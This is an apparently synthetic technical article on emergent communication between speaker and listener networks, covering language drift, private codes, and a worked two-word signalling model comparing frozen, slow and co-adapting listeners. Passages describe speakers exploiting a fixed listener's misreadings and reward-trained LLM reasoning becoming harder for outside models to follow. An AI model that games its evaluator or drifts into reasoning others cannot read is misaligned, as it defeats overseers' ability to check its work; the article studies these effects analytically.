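# Frozen and Co-adapting Listeners as Sources of Private Codes in Language Games

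## Speakers, listeners and what it means to freeze one

A language game is a training exercise for two machine-learning models that must cooperate through messages. One model, the speaker, sees a target or a goal and writes a message about it. The other, the listener, reads the message and acts on it, and both earn a reward when the action is right. The philosopher David Lewis described games of this kind in *Convention* (1969) to explain how signals can acquire meaning without earlier agreement in words. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have trained neural networks on them, partly to study how languages arise and partly to build systems that can talk with people.

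The reward in such a game depends on whether the listener acts correctly, not on whether the message means what a person would take it to mean. Two networks that learn together therefore often settle on a code that works between them but that nobody else can read. The listener's own learning is a likely cause, because training puts no pressure on the speaker to lose its oddities as long as the listener adjusts to them. Freezing the listener (training it first, then holding it fixed while the speaker learns) removes that adjustment. It also fixes the listener's mistakes in place, so the speaker can find and exploit them.

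### One round of the game

In an example round, one cartoon picture shows a girl flying a red kite with a dog sitting beside her, and the other shows the same scene without the dog. A coin toss makes the picture with the dog the target and the other the distractor. The speaker receives both pictures and is told which is the target. The listener receives both in random order and isn't told. The speaker sends "the girl has a dog". The listener scores each picture given those words, turns the scores into probabilities, say 0.9 and 0.1, and picks one. If it picks the target, both models get a reward of 1; otherwise both get 0.

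This is the referential game. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, set up an early neural version with photographs of 463 everyday concepts. Their speaker could send a single, initially meaningless symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. Later versions use whole sentences and more distractors. In *Emergent Natural Language with Communication Games for Improving Image Captioning Capabilities* (2025), for example, the speaker writes in ordinary words and the listener chooses among *K* images. Brandizzi (2023), in *Towards More Human-Like AI Communication*, lists another variant in which the listener may ask for more information before it chooses.

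One variant is the reconstruction game, in which the listener rebuilds the object attribute by attribute from the message alone, with no pictures to choose from, as in *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022). Another is the translation game, in which the speaker translates, for example, a French sentence into English, the listener translates the English into German, and the reward depends on how well the German matches a reference translation.

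### How the two sides learn

The listener has the easier job. Whoever runs the game knows the target, so every round yields a labelled example with the message as input and the right picture as output. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the listener gave to the target. A listener that put 0.9 on the right picture incurs a loss of about 0.11, and one that put 0.1 on it incurs about 2.3. Gradient descent then shifts the listener's weights so that the same message makes the same target more probable next time. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) works the step out for a listener that compares words and objects by similarity: the update pulls the speaker's word towards the target and pushes it away from the distractors. (Its listener also learns to imitate the speaker's word when its own turn to speak comes.)

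That update doesn't use the English meanings of words. If the speaker had sent "boat" for the picture with the dog, the listener would have learned to associate "boat" more strongly with dogs.

For the speaker there is no labelled example, because nobody has said which message was the right one to send. There is also a mathematical obstacle. The speaker samples words, and a word cannot change by a small amount, so the chain rule of calculus has nothing to work on between the listener's error and the speaker's weights. REINFORCE, a learning rule from 1992, gets around this by trial and error. Write $\pi_\theta(m \mid x)$ for the probability that a speaker with weights $\theta$ sends message $m$ when it sees $x$, and $R$ for the reward. The speaker climbs the gradient

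$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m \mid x) \,\right],$$

where $J$ is the average reward. In words: send a message, see what reward comes back, and make that message more probable in proportion to the reward. A reward of 0 changes nothing and a negative reward makes the message less probable. Practitioners usually subtract the average reward first, which, as Rita, Michel and colleagues (2024), in *Language Evolution with Deep Learning*, explain, steadies the estimate without biasing it. The signal is still crude. One number comes back for the whole message, so "the girl has a dog" gets equal credit for "the" and for "dog". But the method needs nothing from the listener except a verdict, and the listener could just as well be a person.

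The alternative is to make the message differentiable. Gumbel-Softmax adds random noise to the speaker's score for each word and converts the scores into weights that sum to one, with nearly all the weight on a single word (for example, 0.97 on "dog" and 0.03 spread over the rest). These weights vary smoothly with the speaker's parameters, so the listener's error can flow back through them. A "straight-through" version sends one definite word forward and uses the soft weights only on the way back. In both versions, the speaker's training signal includes how a little more weight on each word in the vocabulary would have changed the listener's error. *Visual Referential Games Further the Emergence of Disentangled Representations* (2023) uses the straight-through version because it gives this richer signal. Rita and colleagues find it stable but unrealistic, since the exact error passes between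 the two models "as if they were mentally connected".

The same divide appears in work on teams of agents in simulated worlds. *Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Communication Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vanneste, Van Wijnsberghe and colleagues, 2021) describes two methods that Foerster and colleagues proposed in 2016. In RIAL, each agent uses only reward to learn what to send. In DIAL, gradients travel through the channel from the receiving agent to the sending agent, which reduces trial and error.

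### Freezing, blocking and choosing partners

Discussions of private codes often run together three changes to this set-up, and they do different things.

Freezing a listener means keeping its weights fixed while the speaker learns. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) first trained a listener on messages from an artificial speaker, which chose the human caption of the target that shared the fewest words with the distractor's captions. They then froze the listener and used it only to reward a new speaker. If the new speaker sends "boat" for a dog, the listener still interprets "boat" as it did before, so only the speaker can adapt. What the speaker learns therefore depends heavily on the listener's earlier training. A listener trained on English captions pulls the speaker more or less towards English, but one frozen while using a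 private code it had developed with another speaker would teach that code.

Blocking the gradient changes the speaker's learning signal: the listener's error no longer passes back through the message, so the speaker has to learn from reward. The listener may keep learning as before. A speaker trained by REINFORCE never receives that gradient, so the pair can co-adapt without it. The speaker comes to prefer messages that the listener reads correctly, while the listener learns to read whatever the speaker sends. A frozen listener can still pass gradients back. The training program calculates how the listener's output would change if the message changed and passes this information to the speaker, without updating the listener's weights.

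The term "stop-gradient" adds to the confusion. Programs that implement REINFORCE apply a stop-gradient operator to the reward, and Rita and colleagues write it into their loss. The operator makes the optimiser treat the reward as a constant. This is routine and does not freeze the speaker or the listener.

The remaining change concerns whom the listener learns from. *To Populate Is To Regulate* (Fitzgerald, 2019) uses a population of agents in which each plays with several partners. With such a population, an experimenter can also let the listener learn from its rounds with some speakers but not others, while still rewarding the excluded speakers. Those speakers then face a listener whose weights keep changing but which never adapts to their habits.

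| Set-up | Does the listener change? | Does it adapt to this speaker? | What the speaker learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint listener, differentiable message | Yes | Yes | The listener's error gradient |
| Joint listener, gradient blocked | Yes | Yes | Reward only |
| Frozen listener, differentiable message | No | No | The listener's error gradient |
| Frozen listener, reward only | No | No | Reward only |
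| Listener that learns from other partners only | Yes | No | Either |

An experiment that moves from the top row to the fourth changes two things at once, so its result cannot show which one mattered.

### Drift and private codes

A speaker may start out with a natural language, usually because it first learned to caption images or translate. If it later departs from that language, researchers call the change *language drift*. In 2020, Lazaridou and colleagues proposed dividing drift into three types, and the picture of the girl, the kite and the dog can illustrate each.

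*Structural drift* is the loss of grammar and fluency, as when the speaker sends "girl girl dog dog dog". A person may well guess the right picture from this message, but it is no longer grammatical English.

*Semantic drift* occurs when the literal meaning of a message no longer fits its target. For example, the speaker might send the grammatical sentence "the girl has a boat" for a picture with no boat, because the speaker and listener have come to use "boat" to mean dogs.

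*Pragmatic drift*, in which the speaker relies on an interpretation that a human would not give, is harder to see because the sentence can still be fluent and true. The speaker sends "the girl is flying a kite", which is true of both pictures, so a person can only guess which one is the target. The trained listener picks the target every time, because it and the speaker have come to use "flying" when there is a dog and "holding" when there is none.

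The term now has a wider use. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, apply it to large language models that write out their reasoning before they answer and that earn reward only for a correct final answer. They define drift as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between human language and the model's output, given a prompt $x$:

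$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^{(\mathrm{HL})}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right].$$

Here $P^{(\mathrm{HL})}$ is the distribution of reasoning and answers that humans would produce. The definition covers answers as well as wording, so by this definition a model has drifted a long way if it reliably gives the right answer, in flawless English, to a question most people get wrong. The definition also does not distinguish between the three types above.

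A *private code* is a way of using messages that succeeds with the listener from training but fails with held-out listeners, human or artificial, that took no part in the speaker's training. By this test, a code can be more or less private. Drift alone does not make a code private, since the girl-girl-dog-dog speaker has drifted and a stranger can still follow it.

Lazaridou and colleagues ran an early version of it in 2016. Their speaker alternated between playing the game and learning the conventional names of objects, so that its symbols corresponded to English words. They then took 298 image pairs on which the trained listener had chosen correctly, showed each pair and its word to ten people, and asked which picture fitted the word better. People chose the target 68% of the time, where chance was 50% and the listener's score was 100% by selection, so they recovered a good part of the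 code but far from all of it. For example, the speaker, which had a small vocabulary, used the word "dolphin" for a picture of open sea, and all ten people chose the right picture.

Sullivan and Koller use outside readers in much the same way. They cut off a model's written reasoning at successive points and had three other language models, which did not see the question, guess the model's eventual answer. For two of the three small models they trained (Llama and Gemma, at about one billion parameters), reasoning learned from reward was harder for these outsiders to follow than reasoning learned from worked examples, even between versions of similar accuracy. Copies of the same model trained on reward from different random seeds also followed each other's reasoning less well than copies trained on examples did. For the third model, Qwen, reward training made the reasoning almost no harder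 for outsiders to follow, and most of its gain from that training came from learning to stop once it had answered. These are small models tested on a single set of school mathematics problems, but the pattern in Llama and Gemma is what a held-out listener test is meant to detect.

A held-out listener must not train on the speaker's messages before it is tested. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, instead use a "probe" listener, which starts from scratch after the speaker has finished training. The probe trains on the speaker's messages until it interprets them as well as it can, which shows whether the messages carry the information at all. Even a thoroughly private code can get a perfect score on this test, because the probe learns the code.

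### What each measure misses

Training increases *success with the training listener*, but this measure does not show whether the code is private. It can even overstate how well the pair communicates. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) separately counts rounds in which agents earn the reward although the listener did not do what the speaker intended. In a population of three agents, the share of such rounds was 44% after 100 episodes and still 27% after 500, when the average reward had reached 0.75. By 5,000 episodes it had fallen to 6%.

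*Success with held-out listeners* is the most direct measure, but its reliability depends on the listener chosen. A weak listener can fail even when the message is clear. A listener that learned from the same data as the training listener may share its errors and so succeed on a message that no person would understand. The test can also be reversed to evaluate listeners. *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* (2020) evaluates a listener by its reward when it plays with an expert speaker of the target language.

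*Success with human listeners* settles the question that most people care about, but it is slow and costly, and humans adapt too. Lazaridou and colleagues collected 400 judgements per speaker in 2020 and mixed the messages of similar speakers within a session, so that annotators would not pick up the habits of any one of them. A person who does pick up a partner's habits is doing something ordinary. The speakers in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) learn to shorten their messages over repeated rounds with the same partner, and human listeners respond to them faster as a result. A newcomer who saw only the last and shortest message might fail, and it would be odd to call that a fault in the speaker. (That study also ran some of its comparisons with GPT-5-mini in the listener's place and found similar trends.)

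*Overlap with reference text* can be measured without a listener. The usual score, BLEU, counts how many of a message's one- to four-word sequences also occur in sentences that people wrote for the same item, and penalizes messages that are too short. If the human caption is "a girl is flying a kite next to her dog", the message "the dog keeps her company" scores close to zero even though it identifies the target. "A girl is flying a kite" scores far higher but doesn't help identify the target.

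*Likelihood under a language model* is the probability that a separate model, trained on ordinary text, assigns to the message. It is low for garbled messages such as "girl girl dog dog dog", but it can't show that a fluent message such as "the girl has a boat" doesn't match the picture unless the separate model also sees the picture. Commonplace sentences score higher, and so do short ones, because each added word multiplies the score by another probability below one. Neither likelihood nor text overlap takes the distractor into account, so neither can detect pragmatic drift. The only common proxy for pragmatic drift is the gap between success with the training listener and success with people.

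Agents' language can also move further from human usage while they understand one another well. *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context* (2026) measures this semantic drift as the distance between the agents' colour words and the human colour vocabulary they learned first, and finds that playing with many listeners tends to increase it. So even a code that thirty agents share may be private from a human point of view.

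### Two explanations to tell apart

On the *co-adaptation* explanation, private codes arise because the speaker and listener adjust to each other. Rita and colleagues (2022) make this precise by showing that the loss in a Lewis game splits into the ambiguity of the speaker's messages and the listener's distance from the best possible reading of them. If the listener always adapted perfectly, the second part would vanish, and the speaker would only have to avoid using one message for two objects. Any unambiguous code would then work as well as English. If co-adaptation is the main cause, using a frozen listener that learned from human language should largely prevent private codes, and the speaker's success with that listener should carry over to people.

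On the *exploitation* explanation, private codes do not depend on the listener's learning. Every trained listener misreads some messages, and a speaker that optimises hard enough against the listener's scores will find messages that score well because of those misreadings. Freezing the listener does not prevent this and may make it worse, since training no longer shifts or corrects its errors. The gap between the training listener and people should then persist when the listener is frozen, and widen as the speaker searches harder or gets a more precise signal, such as the listener's gradient.

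A listener trained jointly with the speaker is also imperfect, so a private code that arises under joint training could come from the joint training, the listener's imperfections, or both. Separating these explanations requires comparisons that keep the speaker, task and learning signal the same, vary whether the listener learns, and have someone outside the pair judge the messages.

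## What the mathematics of a two-word signalling game shows

A very small language game is enough to prove that co-adaptation can produce a private code even when the listener starts with the right meanings. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) reduces the game to two messages and one adjustable number per player. Readers can solve this version with pen and paper, and can change whether the listener learns without changing anything else.

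### The model

The speaker sees a triangle or a square, each half of the time, and sends either "push red" or "push blue". The listener sees only the message and pushes a red or a blue button. Both players earn 1 if the listener pushes red for a triangle or blue for a square, and 0 otherwise.

The speaker sends "push red" for a triangle with probability $\theta_I$, and "push blue" for a square with the same probability. The listener pushes the button that the message names with probability $\theta_E$. (The subscripts come from "instructor" and "executor", the paper's words for speaker and listener.) A listener with $\theta_E = 1$ always follows the English meaning, one with $\theta_E = 0$ always pushes the other button, and one with $\theta_E = ½$ guesses. Jacob and colleagues call it semantic drift when a listener starts above ½, closer to the English meaning, and ends below it, closer to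 the swapped one.

A round can succeed in two ways. Either the speaker picks the right words and the listener follows them, or the speaker picks the wrong words and the listener misreads them, so that the two errors cancel. The expected reward adds up both cases:

$$J = \theta_I\,\theta_E + (1-\theta_I)(1-\theta_E).$$

### Why reward alone cannot favour English

$J$ stays the same if both players swap the two messages, replacing $\theta_I$ with $1-\theta_I$ and $\theta_E$ with $1-\theta_E$, because its two terms just change places. Every pair of players therefore has a mirror image that uses the words the other way round and earns the same reward. Perfect English ($\theta_I=\theta_E=1$) and the perfectly swapped code ($\theta_I=\theta_E=0$) both earn 1. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes the same two solutions for arbitrary signals, where either would do. Here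 the signals are English phrases, so it matters a good deal which one the players reach, but the reward is the same for both. If a pair ends up with English, the cause must be its starting point or something added to the reward.

The argument extends beyond two words. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, show that in any cooperative game, relabelling states and actions for both players in a way that preserves the rules also preserves their reward. The reward can fall when players from different pairs play together. In one example, two players each choose one of ten identical levers and score a point if they choose the same one. Players trained together settle on a lever and score every time, but they fail with partners from other training runs, who have settled on other levers. In the two-word game, a speaker from an English pair scores 0 with a listener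 from a swapped pair.

Hu and colleagues' remedy is to train each player with a partner whose labels are randomly permuted, so that it learns to avoid arbitrary conventions. This doesn't help here, because if the listener's words are swapped half the time, every speaker scores ½ whatever code it uses. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021) makes communication between strangers feasible by penalizing some messages more than others and making some intents more common than others. Strangers could then, for example, all use the least penalized message for the most common intent. They would understand each other, but they would have no incentive to use the words with their English meanings.

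In *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026) tested four learning methods on games with two states, two signals and two actions. In one family of these games, a code and its swapped version were both strict equilibria, meaning that a player who changes its behaviour alone does worse. All four methods reliably reached one of the two, and the researchers counted either as a success. They also proved that, under two standard methods, players who start close enough to a strict equilibrium converge to it, whether it is the intended code or the swapped one.

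Sullivan and Koller prove a related result for their reasoning models. The expected reward is the probability of the right answer, summed over every text that might precede it, so the text can move arbitrarily far from human usage without any loss of reward. Supervised training on fixed examples puts a finite limit on that distance, because the loss also covers the text. But the theorem about reward shows only what is possible, because its definition of a training run includes any sequence of models whose reward never falls, even sequences that no actual learning rule would produce. Finding out where training leads requires examining the gradients.

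### Where joint training leads

The slopes of $J$ are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_I} = 2\left(\theta_E - \tfrac12\right), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_E} = 2\left(\theta_I - \tfrac12\right).$$

Jacob and colleagues drop the factor of 2, which only changes the unit of time, and let both players learn in infinitely small steps:

$$\frac{d\theta_I}{dt} = \theta_E - \tfrac12, \qquad \frac{d\theta_E}{dt} = \theta_I - \tfrac12.$$

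Each player moves towards the code that its partner currently favours, and moves faster the more strongly the partner favours it. The speaker learns English when the listener is above ½, and the listener unlearns it when the speaker is below ½. If they start on opposite sides of ½, they move towards each other, and the outcome depends on which crosses ½ first.

Adding the two equations settles it. Write $s = \theta_I + \theta_E - 1$, which is how far the two numbers together lie above or below the border. Then

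$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \left(\theta_E - \tfrac12\right) + \left(\theta_I - \tfrac12\right) = s, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s(t) = s(0)\,e^{t}.$$

Subtracting them shows that the difference $\theta_I - \theta_E$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-t}$. The players come to agree, while their joint lean towards one code or the other grows exponentially. If $s$ starts below zero, both numbers fall to 0.

This is the paper's Proposition 1. Joint training ends in the swapped code whenever $\theta_I + \theta_E < 1$ at the start, even if the listener began with the right meanings. Because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, Jacob and colleagues also check what happens when one of them reaches either limit, and find that the other moves to the same value. If the sum is exactly 1, both drift towards ½, where the messages carry no information and both slopes are zero.

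Take a speaker at $\theta_I = 0.2$ and a listener at $\theta_E = 0.6$. The listener leans towards English, but the speaker uses the wrong words four times out of five. The sum is 0.8, so the pair should drift. The solution is

$$\theta_I(t) = \tfrac12 - 0.1e^{t} - 0.2e^{-t}, \qquad \theta_E(t) = \tfrac12 - 0.1e^{t} + 0.2e^{-t}.$$

At first the speaker improves, because the listener is still above ½. But the listener is moving three times as fast in the other direction, and it crosses ½ at $t = \tfrac12\ln 2 \approx 0.35$, when the speaker has only reached about 0.22. Both then lean towards the swapped code and reinforce each other. The speaker reaches 0 at $t \approx 1.52$ and the listener at $t \approx 1.69$, by which time their expected reward has risen from 0.44 to 1.

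How often this happens depends on where the players start. If every combination with the listener above ½ is equally likely, a quarter of them drift. In all of these, the speaker starts below ½, meaning it uses the wrong words more often than the right ones. When both players start above ½, the sum exceeds 1 and joint training takes them to perfect English. So if two agents that both begin with decent English drift away from it, Proposition 1 doesn't explain why, and the cause is something the model omits.

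### The same speaker with a frozen listener

Jacob and colleagues do not analyse a frozen listener, but the case follows from their equations. Set the listener's rate of change to zero and keep everything else. The speaker then moves at a constant speed of $\theta_E - ½$, which is 0.1 in the example:

$$\theta_I(t) = 0.2 + 0.1t.$$

It crosses ½ at $t = 3$ and reaches 1 at $t = 8$. The speaker now uses English perfectly, although it started with the same bad habits as before. But the expected reward, $0.4 + 0.2\,\theta_I$, rises no higher than 0.6, because the listener pushes the wrong button 40% of the time and no message can lower that rate.

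If a person who reads English perfectly replaces the listener, they push the wrong button every time with the speaker from joint training and score 0. With the speaker that learned from a frozen listener, they score 1. Training reward ranks the two speakers in the opposite order. The jointly trained speaker, which only its training partner understands, receives 1, while the other receives 0.6.

Freezing the listener does harm when it starts below ½. Suppose the listener starts at 0.4 and the speaker at 0.9. The speaker gets less reward for using English than it would for using the swapped code, so its value falls by 0.1 per unit of time and reaches 0 at $t = 9$. Its reward has then risen to 0.6, as in the earlier example, but a person would always misunderstand it. Joint training would have led this pair to English, since their starting values sum to 1.3. The listener would have crossed ½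 at $t \approx 0.26$, while the speaker was still far above ½.

With a frozen listener, the speaker's starting point does not affect the final code. This is an advantage if the listener is more reliable than the speaker, and a drawback otherwise.

### A listener that learns slowly

A frozen listener is the extreme case of a slow one. In *Responsiveness and Robustness in the David Lewis Signaling Game*, Brusse and Bruner (2017) studied an evolutionary version of the game, where strategies spread through separate populations of speakers and listeners according to their success. A "slow-down factor" reduces the rate of change in either population, and at its maximum it stops change completely. When one state of the world was more common than the other, more simulations reached a working code if the listeners were slowed to half or a tenth of their speed, and fewer did if the speakers were slowed.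 Slow listeners give the speakers time to adopt the code that best suits the listeners' initial habits. The study asked whether a working code would emerge, not which of the two possible codes it would be.

The two-word model can answer the second question, again by an extension that the paper by Jacob and colleagues does not contain. Let the listener learn $r$ times as fast as the speaker:

$$\frac{d\theta_I}{dt} = \theta_E - \tfrac12, \qquad \frac{d\theta_E}{dt} = r\left(\theta_I - \tfrac12\right).$$

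The plain sum no longer grows at a constant rate, but a weighted sum does. Put $s_r = \sqrt r\,(\theta_I - ½) + (\theta_E - ½)$. Its rate of change is

$$\sqrt r\left(\theta_E - \tfrac12\right) + r\left(\theta_I - \tfrac12\right) = \sqrt r\, s_r,$$

so $s_r$ keeps its initial sign and grows exponentially. The pair ends in the swapped code when

$$\sqrt r\left(\theta_I - \tfrac12\right) + \left(\theta_E - \tfrac12\right) < 0$$

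at the start. With $r = 1$ this is Proposition 1. In the example it becomes $-0.3\sqrt r + 0.1 < 0$, so the listener must learn at more than one ninth of the speaker's speed for the pair to drift.

At one sixteenth of the speed, the listener still falls at first, from 0.6 to about 0.57. But the speaker crosses ½ at $t \approx 3.9$, while the listener is still on the English side, and the speaker's messages then raise the listener's value. Both eventually reach 1. The table compares the three cases, all starting from $\theta_I = 0.2$ and $\theta_E = 0.6$.

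| Listener's speed relative to the speaker's | Final $\theta_I$ | Final $\theta_E$ | Reward with the training listener | Reward with a perfect reader of English | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ($r = 1$) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.7 |
| One sixteenth ($r = 1/16$) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20.9 |
| Frozen ($r = 0$) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 8 |

In this example the slow listener gives the best final result, because it changes too slowly to pick up the speaker's errors but learns from the speaker once those errors are gone. However, this pair takes about twelve times as long to reach full reward as the pair whose speaker and listener learn equally fast.

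Slowness isn't a guarantee. For a listener above ½ and a speaker below it, the critical speed is

$$r = \left(\frac{\theta_E - \tfrac12}{\tfrac12 - \theta_I}\right)^2.$$

Starting the listener at 0.55 instead of 0.6 halves its head start and lowers the critical speed from one ninth to one thirty-sixth. If all starts with the listener above ½ are again equally likely, the share that drifts is $\sqrt r/4$ for a listener no faster than the speaker. A quarter of starts drift when the listener is as fast as the speaker, and a sixteenth drift when it is a sixteenth as fast. A listener that learns almost instantly adopts whatever code the speaker favours, regardless of its own initial English. Experiments on learning speed would be needed to tell whether real networks show such a threshold.

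### One listener, two tasks

Jacob and colleagues propose a different protection, which leaves the listener free to learn at full speed. They add a second task with the opposite rule, in which blue is the right button for a triangle and red for a square. Each task has its own speaker, but both speakers share one listener, which isn't told which task is being played and so has to rely on the message.

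Let $\theta_{I1}$ and $\theta_{I2}$ be the probabilities that the first and second speakers send "push red" for a triangle. For the first speaker, good English means $\theta_{I1} = 1$, as before. For the second it means $\theta_{I2} = 0$, because its triangles call for the blue button. With each task taking half of the play, the equations are

$$\frac{d\theta_{I1}}{dt} = \tfrac12\left(\theta_E - \tfrac12\right), \quad \frac{d\theta_{I2}}{dt} = -\tfrac12\left(\theta_E - \tfrac12\right), \quad \frac{d\theta_E}{dt} = \tfrac12\left(\theta_{I1} - \theta_{I2}\right).$$

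Proposition 2 states that no drift occurs if the listener starts above ½ and the two speakers start with equal parameters, whatever that shared value is. The last equation shows why. Suppose both speakers start at 0.2, so both usually send "push blue" for a triangle. That message is wrong in the first task, where it pulls the listener towards the swapped code, and right in the second, where it pulls the listener equally hard towards English. The two pulls cancel, so the listener initially stays where it is.

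The speakers don't stay where they are. Since the listener leans towards English, the first speaker's number rises and the second's falls, each in the direction that is correct English for its task. A positive gap opens between them, and that gap pushes the listener up. Until one of the numbers reaches its limit, the listener follows

$$\theta_E(t) = \tfrac12 + \left(\theta_E(0) - \tfrac12\right)\cosh\!\left(\frac{t}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

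where the hyperbolic cosine starts at 1 and only grows. The speakers' starting value doesn't appear. From 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, all three players reach perfect English at about $t = 5.1$, and the listener never falls below 0.6 on the way. The same first speaker and the same listener, trained as a pair, ended in the swapped code.

The assumption of equal starts is essential to this. The same equations give drift whenever

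$$\left(\theta_E - \tfrac12\right) + \frac{\theta_{I1} - \theta_{I2}}{\sqrt2} < 0$$

at the start. Speakers at 0.2 and 0.8 both use the swapped code in their own tasks, so their pulls add up instead of cancelling, and they drag a listener at 0.6 across the border. Equal starts are plausible when both speakers are copies of one model, as they were in the experiment with a strategy game that accompanies the proof.

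The protection against drift comes from the two tasks using the same words for opposite purposes, so a speaker's habit of misusing a word in one task is correct usage in the other. Adding a second speaker with the first task would not help. The listener would learn from every round while each speaker learned from only half of them, so the listener would in effect learn twice as fast as its partners, which makes drift more likely.

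The symmetry argument still holds. Swapping the messages for all three players leaves the total reward unchanged, so a listener that starts below ½ ends at 0 and brings both speakers to 0 as well. The second task protects whatever meaning the listener began with, as freezing does, but still lets the listener improve.

### What the model leaves out

With two messages, a frozen listener needs to understand very little English to teach it to the speaker. The speaker learns to send whichever message is most likely to produce the right action, so the correct phrase only has to work more often than the other one. This can happen even when the listener usually responds to the correct phrase with the wrong action. Suppose the listener obeys "push red" 90% of the time but "push blue" only 40% of the time. When the speaker sees a square and the right action is to push blue, "push blue" succeeds in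 40% of rounds and "push red" in 10%, so the speaker still learns to send "push blue".

A large vocabulary removes that safety. The correct phrase must now produce the right action more reliably than every other string the speaker can produce, including nonsense. If a frozen listener obeys "push red" with probability 0.9 but pushes red with probability 0.95 on reading "red red push", the speaker switches to the nonsense string. The two-word model has no third message, so it can show co-adaptation but not this kind of exploitation. This is partly why freezing a good listener looks favourable in the model.

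Using one number per player also rules out some failures. A speaker can't send "push red" for everything, because the same number governs both shapes. Speakers can do this in Brusse and Bruner's version, and some populations stop communicating when one state is more common than the other. Listeners always act as if the common state held, so speakers have no incentive to distinguish the two. *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game* reports that a simple form of trial-and-error learning always approaches a perfect code with two states, but with more than two it can settle on a code that uses the same signal for several states. *Dynamics in atomic signaling games* (2013) notes a similar result for evolutionary dynamics, which can settle where communication is less efficient than it could be. Jacob and colleagues leave larger games and more complex agents to future work.

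The equations follow expected reward exactly, but real training estimates it from a limited number of rounds. A pair that starts at 0.42 and 0.6 is 0.02 on the safe side of the border, and a few unlucky rounds could move it to the other side. For the same reason, the model is the same for a speaker that receives the listener's gradient and one that learns from reward alone. REINFORCE gives the same gradient on average, and the two methods differ in their noise and in how the soft message approximates a definite word.

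Finally, the model takes $\theta_E$ as given. In practice it comes from a finite set of human examples, which may contain hundreds of uses of one word and three of another. A listener trained on them can be well above the border for the common word but below its nearest competitor for the rare one, and freezing the listener preserves both conditions.

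## Experiments with codes invented from scratch

The two-word game begins with English phrases whose meanings the players can keep or lose. In most experiments on language games, the networks instead begin with random weights and no language, and the symbols acquire a use only during training. These experiments can't show drift away from English, but they show clearly how the listener's learning shapes a code. Rita and colleagues examined this in the 2022 paper that introduced the probe listener. They worked out which part of the loss each network can reduce, and then changed how the listener learns.

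### Two parts of one loss

Their main experiments use the reconstruction game. An object $x$ comes up with probability $p(x)$, and the speaker sends a message $m$ with probability $\pi_\theta(m \mid x)$. The listener, whose weights are $\phi$, then gives each possible object a probability $\rho_\phi(x \mid m)$. Both networks learn to reduce the listener's usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,m}\left[\log \rho_\phi(x \mid m)\right].$$

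Now hold the speaker fixed and ask how well any listener could do. The best one would know how often the speaker uses each message for each object, and would apply Bayes' rule:

$$\rho^*(x \mid m) = \frac{p(x)\,\pi_\theta(m \mid x)}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,\pi_\theta(m \mid x')}.$$

This is the speaker's posterior, the chance that the object was $x$ given that the speaker sent $m$. In any round, the actual listener's loss equals the best listener's loss plus a remainder:

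$$-\log \rho_\phi(x \mid m) = -\log \rho^*(x \mid m) + \log \frac{\rho^*(x \mid m)}{\rho_\phi(x \mid m)}.$$

Averaging over all rounds turns the first part into a conditional entropy and the second into an expected Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{H(X \mid M)}_{\text{information loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{m}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho^*(\cdot \mid m)\,\|\,\rho_\phi(\cdot \mid m)\big)\right]}_{\text{co-adaptation loss}}.$$

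The *information loss* measures ambiguity, meaning the uncertainty about the object that remains for a perfect reader of the message. It is zero when every message refers to only one object and highest when the messages are unrelated to the objects. The *co-adaptation loss* is the gap between the ideal reading and the listener's guess. It is zero when the listener reads this speaker as well as anyone could.

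For example, suppose that dogs and kites come up equally often. The speaker sends "ba" for every dog and half of the kites, and "du" for the other kites. When the speaker sends "ba", the object is a dog with probability two thirds. A listener that assigns equal probabilities to dog and kite when it reads "ba", and a probability of 0.8 to kite when it reads "du", has a loss of 0.58. About 0.48 of that is information loss, because even a perfect listener can't tell the "ba" dogs from the "ba" kites. The remaining 0.10 is co-adaptation loss, which the listener could remove by learning the speaker's habits better.

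The listener's weights appear only in the co-adaptation term, so the listener receives gradients only from that term. The speaker receives gradients from both terms, because its choice of messages determines how ambiguous they are and what their ideal reading is.

Rita and colleagues prove that the split also holds for the referential game and for speakers whose reward depends on hits and misses. When the speaker learns from hits and misses but the listener learns from the logarithmic loss, a third term appears, because the two objectives may favour different readings of the same message. They call this term an alignment bias and leave it to later work.

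### What the split implies for a frozen listener

The study contains no experiment in which a speaker learns from a frozen listener, but its formula allows an inference about one. With $\phi$ fixed, the loss is a sum over objects, and the speaker can choose the message for each object without regard to the others. It does best by sending

$$m^*(x) = \arg\max_{m}\, \rho_\phi(x \mid m),$$

the string that makes the listener most confident of $x$. What the string means to anyone else plays no part in the choice, so it may well be nonsense to a person.

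In the example, a speaker facing the frozen listener should send "ba" for every dog, because the listener gives the dog a probability of 0.5 after "ba" and 0.2 after "du". It should send "du" for every kite, which gets 0.8 after "du" and 0.5 after "ba". The total loss then falls to 0.46. Because the messages are now unambiguous, all the remaining loss is co-adaptation loss, and changing the messages cannot reduce it. A joint listener would remove it by learning that "ba" now always means a dog.

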